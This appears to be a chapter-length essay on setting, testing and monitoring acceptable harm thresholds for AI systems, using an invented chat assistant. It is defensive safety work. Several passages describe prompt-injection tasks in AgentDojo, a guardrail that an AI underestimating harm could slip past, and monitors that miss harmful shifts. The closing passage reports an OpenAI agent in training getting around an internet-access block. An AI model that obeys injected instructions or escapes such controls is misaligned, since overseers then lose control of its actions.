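In a small check described in the methodology paper, the researchers secretly replaced 3 of 12 probabilities in a scenario without AI, and an expert reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch wrong values, at least where past incidents offer a guide, but the check involved only one reviewer and didn't test estimates of what AI would change.

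Because experts are scarce, the cyber study also used language models to simulate them. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but the models often predicted smaller effects on quantities, and they gave narrower ranges. Without true values for comparison, the narrower ranges could reflect either better knowledge or overconfidence. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity in using language models to estimate the danger of language models.

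A risk model that covers only some pathways to harm tends to underestimate the total, so it may be able to show that a system exceeds a compliance limit but can't show that the system meets it. Such gaps are likely, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The invented assistant's operator should therefore report its modelled misuse harm separately from the losses it measures. The estimate that users lose 120,000 dollars a month through wrong advice is based on counted events. If the operator added a misuse estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, the total could be too uncertain to show a real improvement in the assistant's advice.

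## Choosing the acceptable level

Suppose the assistant in our example gives unsafe replies to users at risk of suicide in 120 conversations a month. The limit used so far, 1 in 100,000 conversations, allows 100. But that limit was a round number chosen for illustration, and the operator can't determine whether 120 is too many by measuring more accurately. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly set limits by considering the risks people accept in everyday life, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. AI developers often compare the risk from a new model with the risk that already exists without it.

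### Limits from other industries

Under the British nuclear limits cited earlier, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between that level and the "broadly acceptable" 1 in a million, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Supporters like ALARP because a company can't stop improving once it has met the upper limit. Critics call it vague and say it makes companies too cautious.

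British regulators have compared risks with those people accept in common activities such as driving. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a driver benefits from taking the risk, while someone living near a power station may get no extra benefit. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which at least keeps the benefit the same, because both generate electricity.

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the historical record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators required new aircraft to do no worse, which limited all system failures together to one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

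Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. An operator that applied it to all of an assistant's catastrophic failures together would be 100 times stricter than aviation. The opposite mistake is to apply a whole-system limit to each harm class separately. US regulators of rocket launches avoided both mistakes when they merged their limits. They had allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of 90.

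Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, but they agree much less about accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An operator that only needs a precedent can choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

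### Comparison with a person

When a system takes over a human job, the safety record of the people who do it is an obvious limit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crashes per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, and it reports far fewer crashes with injuries. The company knows its own crashes and mileage well, so most of the dispute over this comparison is about the human estimate.

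Police records miss many minor crashes, while a driverless car's sensors record even light contact. Analysts therefore raise the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, and the size of the correction affects the comparison. The human and driverless crash rates must also come from similar roads, since a taxi in a busy city centre meets more hazards per mile than a car on an empty highway. Even with perfect data, someone has to choose which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system can beat it and still be worse than a careful, sober driver.

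Comparing the safety of a self-driving fleet with that of US roads takes longest for deaths, the worst harm. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 per 100 million.

European transport regulation has a general version of this method, under which a new system may pose no more risk than the best existing one. This comparison is harder for a chat assistant because few people do the same job. A nurse, for example, answers questions about medicines but doesn't also give investment advice. The operator therefore needs a separate comparison for each harm class, and the result depends on the choice of baseline, as in the earlier example of users injured by wrong advice on medicines.

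### Costs and benefits

A cost-benefit analysis sets the limit at the point where preventing one more harm event would cost more than the event does. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators do this systematically, with shipping the main exception. Shipping regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. If, for illustration, aviation earned $1 billion per death, a shipping sector that earned $10 billion a year could cause up to 10 deaths a year.

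Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may leave out large benefits such as scientific advances. Revenue can also exceed the actual benefit. An assistant that makes lonely users dependent on it will earn more from them, and under this formula the extra revenue would raise the number of deaths it is allowed to cause.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is badly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and doesn't account well for harms nobody can quantify. One alternative they describe is to test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does acceptably in most of them. This method is already common in planning for climate and disaster risk, but nobody has yet shown how well it works for decisions about advanced AI.

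### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk is* the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want the limit set in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% increase in heart attack deaths means many more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

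A developer can make the added risk look small by choosing a lenient baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Some of these baselines are stricter than others. Suppose a company lets each new model cause up to 10% more harm than the last. Every release passes, but after ten releases the permitted harm is 2.6 times the original level. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

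Competitors' models make an even worse baseline, since two companies can take turns setting their level of expected harm 10% above the other's. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if companies count their rivals' future models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A baseline with a fixed date would prevent this upward drift, and an absolute ceiling would guard against a baseline that was already too dangerous.

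### A rate or a total

A limit of 1 event per 100,000 conversations allows 100 events a month at 10 million monthly conversations and 1,000 at 100 million. If the operator instead limits the monthly total to 100 events, the allowed rate falls to 1 per million conversations when use reaches 100 million.

The better choice depends partly on where the new users come from. If they leave a more dangerous service, overall harm falls as the assistant grows, and a fixed limit on the assistant's total would prevent that improvement. If they would otherwise have had no such conversations, the extra 900 events are new harm. A company can also get around a limit on the total by splitting its service into ten smaller ones with a limit of 100 each, but splitting doesn't help it meet a limit on the rate.

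A rate per conversation doesn't show how much risk one person runs. At one harmful event per 100,000 conversations, someone with 10 conversations a month has about a 1 in 830 chance of harm in a year, and someone with 100 a month has about a 1 in 80 chance. Other industries deal with this by setting one limit on the yearly risk to an individual and another on accidents that kill several people at once. For the assistant, a limit on the rate protects users whatever the size of the service. The total number of events would work better as a trigger for review. When it reaches a stated level, the operator would have to justify the rate again.

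### Three ways to set the assistant's limit

The operator of the invented assistant can apply these methods to unsafe replies to users at risk of suicide. Assume that an unsafe conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death. The assistant has 1 million users. It has 5,000 conversations a month with users at risk, and over a year these involve 20,000 different people.

The British levels apply to a person's yearly risk of death. For 20,000 people, the upper level of 1 in 10,000 allows 2 deaths a year, which corresponds to 2,000 unsafe conversations, or 167 a month. The lower level of 1 in a million allows only 1.7 unsafe conversations a month. The operator shouldn't average the risk over all 1 million users, because most of them are not exposed to this harm. Doing so would allow 83 unsafe conversations a month even at the lower level. Similarly, the US nuclear industry measures individual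 risk among people within a mile of a plant, who are comparable to users at risk of suicide.

If trained volunteers on a crisis line give unsafe advice in 1% of conversations, the same standard would allow the assistant to do so in 50 of its 5,000 conversations a month.

For the cost-benefit analysis, the US Department of Transportation's 14.2 million dollars per statistical life makes one unsafe conversation cost 14,200 dollars. The operator can buy these safeguards in turn:

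| Safeguard | Unsafe conversations a month afterwards | Monthly cost of the safeguard | Cost per unsafe conversation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | – | – |
| More training of the model | 200 | 200,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| A second model that checks replies | 120 | 800,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| People on call to take over | 40 | 4 million dollars | 50,000 dollars |

The first two safeguards are worth their cost and the third is not, so the analysis stops at 120. Under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), the operator has to do more. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than five times the benefit, the operator must pay up to 71,000 dollars to prevent one unsafe conversation, so it has to hire the on-call staff.

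| Method | Permitted per month | Permitted per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| British lower level | 1.7 | 0.017 |
| ALARP, at five times the benefit | 40 | 0.4 |
| As good as the crisis line | 50 | 0.5 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 120 | 1.2 |
| British upper level | 167 | 1.7 |

The strictest limit is 100 times lower than the loosest. At 120 unsafe conversations a month, the assistant passes two of these tests and fails three.

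Most of the rows also depend on the guess that 1 unsafe conversation in 1,000 causes a death. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the British levels allow ten times as many unsafe conversations, and only the extra training is worth its cost, even if the benefits are multiplied by five. The cost-benefit and ALARP limits would then both be 200 a month. The crisis-line comparison would still give 50, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of deaths. That is a good reason to use it here, provided the volunteers' error rate can be measured and isn't unacceptably high. The operator could set the limit at 50 and accept the cost of keeping people on call to meet it.

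### What the law requires

European law comes close to requiring an expected-harm metric. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). Providers of high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand (European Commission, *Article 9*). The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

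Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. It also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Article 9 would probably not apply to a general chat assistant unless its provider offered it for a high-risk purpose.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law.

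The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The German consultation on the draft runs until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). To save time, the two European standards bodies decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation, with any comments left for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A provider that follows the finished standard will therefore still have to choose its own acceptable risk level.

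US state law specifies how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it may be. California's law on the most advanced models, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. Neither definition specifies whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster is "material". SB 53 makes developers liable for breaking their own safety frameworks but sets no risk limit common to all of them.

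| Rule | Number | What the number decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | – |
| Draft European standard | None | – |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ training operations | Which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | Which models the law covers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people, or more than 1 billion dollars | Which disasters count as catastrophic |

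The amount of computation used in training is the only figure in the table that a developer can simply check. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains this figure for the Californian law. It determines who has to follow the rules but doesn't limit how often a system may cause harm. Voluntary guidance doesn't set that limit either. The OECD advises companies to set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, but lets them choose the levels.

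### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk has several advantages over rules about particular safeguards or capabilities. A risk limit refers directly to harm to society. It can use one unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect another that is just as bad, although companies could get this benefit from risk estimates alone. It also forces a company to act on its estimates. And because it leaves the choice of safeguards open, it doesn't become outdated when somebody invents a better safeguard.

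The main objection to setting an acceptable level of risk is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI well. There are few past incidents, analysts may overlook whole categories of danger, and companies know the models while governments know the attackers. Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose supplier can't foresee or prevent every use. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can specify which effects count, for example by including harm by malicious users but not jobs lost to automation.

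Regulators can counter the incentive to produce low estimates by checking the figures or requiring outside assessors. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having separate people estimate each step of an attack, because an assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the total towards a desired answer. But with the work divided, nobody may notice when the steps depend on each other.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto a release. This approach is sensible when the risk estimate comes from a model and could be wrong by a factor of 27. A firm limit is easier to defend when the operator can count the events, as with the assistant's unsafe replies.

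Capability thresholds let a company avoid estimating harm, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that if a threshold isn't linked to a particular accident, the company can't easily show that its safeguards are strong enough for the danger. Capability tests are also a poor guide to risks that don't show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights.

A capability threshold also requires someone to choose a level. Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards once a model can complete the simulated 32-step network attack at all. They prefer this to a cutoff such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, they require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But they calculate the bound with an exact method, under which one success is always enough. For example, one completion in 10 trials gives a lower bound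 of about 0.25%. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would cross the threshold 18% of the time with 10 trials and 87% of the time with 100, so the level depends on the number of trials chosen.

### Risks to some and benefits to others

At 120 unsafe conversations a month, the assistant causes about 1.4 deaths a year, a harm valued at about 20 million dollars. If each of the million users gets 50 dollars of value a year, the total benefit is 50 million dollars and the assistant passes a cost-benefit test. But all of the risk falls on 20,000 users. Each of them has about a 1 in 14,000 chance a year of dying because of the assistant, a harm of about 1,000 dollars at the same valuation, and gets the same 50 dollars of value as everyone else.

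Many philosophers deny that small benefits to a large number of people can justify a grave harm to one. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in severe pain under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable and it is a mistake to add up the viewers' enjoyment.

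The technician is a known victim, but a threshold limits risks to people nobody can yet identify. Johann Frick argues that such risks should be judged by each person's prospects beforehand. On his view, a vaccine that will certainly kill a few children out of millions can be fair to every child if each has a better chance of surviving with it than without it. Opponents reply that somebody is certain to die, and that not knowing who it will be doesn't weaken that person's complaint.

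On the figures above, the assistant passes the cost-benefit test but fails Frick's, because users at risk could expect to be worse off with it. It would pass Frick's test if it also helped those users enough to lower their overall risk of death, for instance by persuading some to call a doctor. An operator that relies on this argument has to measure the benefit in the group that bears the risk, because benefits to people who want help with their letters don't count.

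Koessler and colleagues list consent among the possible grounds for accepting a risk. People may accept dangers for themselves that nobody may force on them. But clicking to accept the terms of service is weak evidence that a user understood the danger, and someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh it. A model can also harm people who never consented, such as a stranger whose address appears in a reply.

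Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since it would also forbid driving, which endangers every pedestrian. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians mostly benefit from a society with cars and ambulances. The stranger may get nothing from the assistant, which supports a much stricter limit on disclosures than on users' financial losses.

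An operator is a poor judge of how much risk others should accept, because it profits from a loose limit and few of the people who die would be its own. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the level, and US nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals. So far, though, the European rules leave the level to the provider. Koessler and colleagues also observe that companies already decide how much risk to accept every time they release a model, even if they never write the number down. An operator that has to set its own limit can at least ask people from the exposed group what they think of it, then publish it with the reasons for it.

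## Testing a system against its threshold and monitoring it afterwards

Reviewers grade 500,000 random conversations with the invented assistant and confirm two with an unsafe reply to a user at risk of suicide. That is 0.4 per 100,000, well under the limit of 1 per 100,000 in the example compliance condition. But two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 1.26 per 100,000, which is over the limit. The assistant therefore fails if its provider has to prove that the rate is under the limit, but passes if the regulator has to prove that it is over. The stricter limit of 50 a month would need the same tests and more data.

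### The burden of proof

If the operator has to show that the system is safe, the upper confidence bound must be below the limit. The assistant's upper bound is 1.26 and the limit is 1, so it fails. If a regulator has to show a breach, the lower confidence bound must be above the limit. The assistant's lower bound is about 0.07, so it passes. With two events in a million conversations, the upper bound would be 0.63, and the assistant would pass under either rule.

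An assistant exactly at the limit causes an average of five events in 500,000 conversations. The operator can show that the assistant is below the limit only if reviewers find at most one event, and the regulator can show that it is above the limit only if they find ten or more. If they find two to nine, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The table gives the chance of passing for assistants with different true rates.

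| True rate per 100,000 | Passes if safety must be shown | Passes if a breach must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 29% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 4% | 97% |
| 2 | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| 3 | Almost 0% | 7% |

Neither rule works well with this much data. Requiring proof of safety rejects 71% of assistants that cause half the permitted harm, and requiring proof of a breach passes 46% of those that cause twice the permitted harm. A larger sample prevents most of these errors. With 3 million conversations, the operator can prove safety if there are no more than 20 events, and an assistant that causes half the permitted harm passes 92% of the time.

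The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a larger sample. When a regulator has to show a breach, the operator benefits from collecting little data. With only 50,000 conversations, an assistant at four times the limit would pass about two-thirds of the time. When the operator has to show safety, the rule of three means it can't pass with fewer than about 300,000 conversations. Before a release, it makes sense to put the burden on the operator, because it holds the logs and can grade more of them. Withdrawing an assistant that people already rely on is different, because losing it can also harm them. In that case, a result between the two bounds is a reason to grade more conversations and tighten the safeguards in the meantime.

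### Setting the error rates from the costs

The 5% in these tests is a convention. An operator or regulator can replace it with a figure based on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability, after the test, that the system is over the limit. Releasing it is the better choice if

p × cost of a wrong release < (1 − p) × cost of a wrong delay

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, p has to be below 1 in 20, or 5%. If it is only four times as bad, p can be up to 20%.

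Unlike a confidence level, p also depends on what people believed before the test. If they considered every rate equally plausible, two events in 500,000 conversations give a p of about 12%. The operator should then release the assistant only if a wrong release is less than seven times as bad as a wrong delay.

Suppose an unacceptable version has twice the permitted rate of unsafe conversations. It causes 100 extra unsafe conversations a month, which cost 1.42 million dollars at the earlier valuation of 14,200 dollars each. If holding back an acceptable version for another month of testing costs 100,000 dollars, the ratio of the two costs is about 14, and the operator should wait. If the delay costs 400,000 dollars, the ratio is below 4, and the operator should release the version.

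That calculation assumes somebody notices the mistake within a month. If it takes six months, a wrong release costs 8.5 million dollars, 21 times as much as the more expensive delay, so the operator should wait in both cases. Good monitoring therefore makes it reasonable to release on weaker evidence. As with the limit itself, the operator shouldn't be the only one to choose the ratio, because users bear most of the cost of a wrong release.

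### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) adjusts one setting of a system until its expected loss is below a target, whereas testing a system leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the assistant drafts answers to questions about investments. A small model gives each draft a risk score, and a filter withholds drafts that score above a cutoff. The loss is 1 if a misleading answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise. Raising the cutoff lets more answers through, so the loss on any given question can rise but never fall. The method requires this property and a known maximum loss, which here is 1.

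The operator collects n past questions, has people label the drafts, and works out the losses at every possible cutoff. It then chooses the highest cutoff for which

(sum of the losses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 questions and a target of 5%, the sum can be at most 49, so the observed loss can be at most 49 ÷ 999, or about 4.9%. The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the next question, used because the actual loss is not yet known.

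The proof compares the operator's cutoff with a second one, the highest at which the losses on the 999 old questions and the next question add up to at most 50. The operator's cutoff can't be higher than the second, because the operator's cutoff already allows for a loss of 1 on the next question. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its average loss is at most 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, at the second cutoff and no higher at the operator's.

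The result depends on the "equally likely" assumption, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It holds if the old questions are a random sample of the same traffic that the filter will handle. A stock market crash that changes what users ask would violate it, as would having a new model write the drafts.

The result is also weaker than a confidence bound, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. If the filter lets through as many misleading answers as the method allows, the true loss at the chosen cutoff will be above 5% nearly half the time, usually by a little. To be 95% confident that the true loss was below 5%, the operator could accept only about 38 misleading answers in 999, or 3.8%. A compliance condition that specifies a confidence level therefore needs a separate test after the operator has set the filter.

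The extra 1 also limits testing for rare harms, because with n labelled cases no cutoff can satisfy a target below 1 ÷ (n + 1). A target of 1 in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 labelled cases, even if none of them had any loss.

### Agents that do harm over several steps

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents. In its example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each action may look harmless when graded alone. Even if the grader flags the email, one harmful action among 20 is a rate of only 5%, although the task ended in a leak.

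A gate in front of the agent scores each proposed action with a fixed formula and hands control to a person or a sandbox before the first action that scores above the cutoff. The loss is 1 if any harm on a list fixed in advance occurred before the handoff, even if the agent later repaired the damage. The cutoff is chosen by replaying logged tasks to see where each possible cutoff would have stopped them.

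They tested the gate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which the material an agent reads can contain hidden instructions from an attacker. They had 984 logged tasks for each of two small models and randomly assigned half to calibration and half to testing, repeating the split 200 times. The table compares a 5% limit on harmful steps with a 5% limit on tasks in which harm occurred.

| Result | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
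|---|---|---|
| Tasks with harm, no gate | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Tasks with harm, limit on steps | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Tasks with harm, limit on tasks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Tasks that the gate stopped, limit on tasks | About 52% | 99% |

For Qwen2.5, the limit on steps prevented no harm, because harmful steps were already below 5% of the total. The limit on tasks met its target, but with Qwen3 the gate did so by stopping almost everything. The two gates also received different information, so they are not directly comparable.

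The "G" in G-CARB refers to a graph that links each proposed action to the earlier steps it depends on, so that the scoring formula can ignore the rest. At the 5% limit, the Qwen2.5 agent completed 10 percentage points more tasks when the gate used this graph than when it used the full history. But the agent did about as well when the gate used the same number of earlier steps chosen at random. The choice of steps mattered only in artificial tasks built to test its effect. There, G-CARB stopped none of the harmless tasks, while the gate stopped a third of them when it used the full history and two-thirds when it used random steps.

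Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average and only for the harms on their list. Nobody has independently checked the program that records those harms, and it can miss private data that an agent has paraphrased. Replaying logs also cannot show how an agent would react to a warning or a chance to try again.

One of their experiments shows how the protection can disappear. They set the cutoff on artificial tasks, half of which ended in a leak, and then removed both the data labels and the exact wording that connected the steps. With the cutoff unchanged, the share of tasks with a leak rose from zero back to 50%, the same as without a gate. The method also has a limited range. With 492 calibration tasks, the lowest target it can certify is about 0.2% of tasks, 200 times the assistant's limit of 1 in 100,000.

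### A limit on each query and a limit on the deployment

A gate or filter checks one action or reply at a time, so even a strict check on every reply doesn't establish that the system as a whole is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail withholds an answer if the AI predicts that giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. A different threshold applies to the harm that would follow from deploying the AI with this guardrail.

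Even if every reply meets its limit, the deployment may not meet its own, partly because small risks add up. If a guardrail allows every reply with a risk of up to 1 in a million, and the invented assistant gives 100 million replies a month, the expected number of harmful replies could be as high as 100. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a month, the limit on each reply would have to be 1 in 10 billion, and nobody can estimate the risk of a single reply that precisely.

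Even if someone could add up the harm estimates for every query, the total wouldn't be enough, because the guardrail relies on the AI's own predictions. An AI that underestimated harm on certain queries could pass every check and still exceed the limit for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is unlikely to produce such an AI, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and the training wouldn't reward that. Their argument is mathematical and depends on assumptions about training, and they concede that its main requirement is hard to verify from an AI's behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse, both of which an operator has to count. An operator can therefore check a limit on the whole deployment only by measuring the deployment's overall harm rate.

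### Testing again and again

A system that passes once can fail later, because its model, its users and the world all change. Repeating the test can detect this, but each repetition adds another chance of error. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. When the operator has to show safety, the error is instead a false pass. If an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, it has up to a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12.

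The same thing happens when an operator keeps adding data to a single test and checks the result along the way. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations each. An ordinary lower bound with a permitted error rate of 10% stayed within that rate when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

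A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each moment, with a stated small probability that any of them is ever wrong. The operator can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the system is within its limit. The operator starts with one imaginary dollar. Every harmful conversation doubles the money, and every harmless one reduces it by about 1 part in 100,000, so 100,000 harmless conversations leave 37 cents of each dollar. The operator raises the alarm if the money reaches 20 dollars, because if the true rate of harmful conversations is at or below the limit of 1 per 100,000, the bet makes no money on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that amount.

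This freedom makes the test somewhat slower. After 500,000 conversations, the bet needs 12 harmful ones to reach 20 dollars, while a single test planned for that sample size needs only ten to raise the alarm. If the true rate is 3 per 100,000, the alarm comes after roughly 300,000 conversations on average, and if it is 2 per 100,000, after about 850,000. An operator that grades all its traffic would reach 850,000 in under three days, but one that grades 100,000 conversations a month would take more than eight months.

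### A test that ignores harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect when a model in use has become worse. Before release, they compute an upper bound on the model's average loss from a labelled sample. After release, they keep updating a lower bound on its average loss in use. The alarm goes off when

lower bound since release > upper bound before release + tolerance

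The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two bounds. This holds however the data drifts, provided the loss has a maximum. The paper also mentions a variant in which an operator with a compliance threshold puts that fixed number on the right-hand side of the alarm condition.

The test responds only to changes that make the results worse. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted images. Only shifting the digits to one side consistently raised the error rate by more than the permitted 10%, although this distortion arguably looks the mildest to a human. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised an alarm for harmless distortions.

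Its main weakness for a harm threshold is that it tracks the average since release. The faulty update in the earlier example pushed one month's rate far over the limit but left the yearly average within it, so a test of the average would miss it. An evaluator can fix this by starting a new test every month, keeping the old ones running, and acting on the first alarm from any of them. If each test has an error rate of 5%, false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average.

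### Monitoring with few labels or none

Both bounds require someone to determine whether each sampled case was harmful, which is slow and expensive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) avoids labelling cases after release by training a second model to estimate the first model's error on each case. These estimates are poor, but they only need to separate the worst cases from the rest. The method uses labelled data from before release to set a cutoff above which at most a fifth of the flagged cases are false positives, then tracks the share of new cases above that cutoff.

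The method was tested on US census data. For each state, a model was trained on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and was run on the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the changes that made a model worse, on average about 430 cases after the change began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Simply putting the estimated errors into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected 1% of these changes.

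This is a large improvement, but the method still missed half of the harmful changes. The limit on false alarms also assumes that harmless cases exceed the cutoff no more often after release than before, which nobody can check without labels. If many medical students start using the assistant and ask about overdoses, that assumption fails and the monitor raises a false alarm. If users find a new way to get harmful replies that the second model doesn't detect, the monitor raises no alarm. An operator can use such a monitor as an early warning, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of compliance.

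In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use one case with a true label and 15 that only a model has labelled at each time step. They use the true labels to correct the model's labels, a method called prediction-powered inference. This correction keeps the limit on false alarms valid however bad the model's labels are, although bad labels do delay the alarm.

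In a test with images that became steadily noisier, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, a method that used only the true labels at about step 800, and another group's method without labels never did. In a second test, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

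Saving 30 or 40 steps out of 200 or more is useful but modest. A better labelling model helps more, since the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1, compared with 509 for the weakest model tested. The researchers also allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%, which is high for a test that might take a product offline, and a stricter rate would lengthen the delays. Errors were common in these experiments, but at 1 harm event in 100,000 conversations, one labelled case per step would almost never contain harm. The assistant's operator would therefore do better to use most of its human labels on flagged conversations, as in the earlier comparison of methods.

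### What to do after an alarm

Operators need to decide how they will respond to an alarm before it happens, because afterwards they will be under pressure to explain it away. The response has four stages: confirming the breach, containing the harm, correcting the cause and retesting.

An operator should act before a system reaches its threshold. Suppose an assistant is permitted 100 unsafe conversations a month and its operator grades all the traffic. The operator might set a trigger at 80 confirmed unsafe conversations. An assistant whose true average is 100 would set off this trigger in 98% of months, and one whose average is 60 would do so in fewer than 1%. A lower trigger would give earlier warning but more false alarms. When the operator grades only a sample, the monthly estimate varies more, so the trigger has to be further below the threshold to catch a breach as reliably.

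To confirm a breach, people recheck the flagged conversations. They also retest the grader, since the apparent breach may come from a change in the grader rather than in the assistant. Confirmation needs a deadline because any harm to users continues in the meantime. For severe harms, the operator should contain the problem before confirming the breach.

Containing the harm can mean going back to the previous version, tightening the filter, or sending risky conversations to people on call. The operator needs to know in advance that each option works and how much harm it would cause through refusals. The delay between an alert and a response can also matter. In September 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company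 after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. A monthly measurement of the rate, or a confirmation stage that took days, would have been too slow to help.

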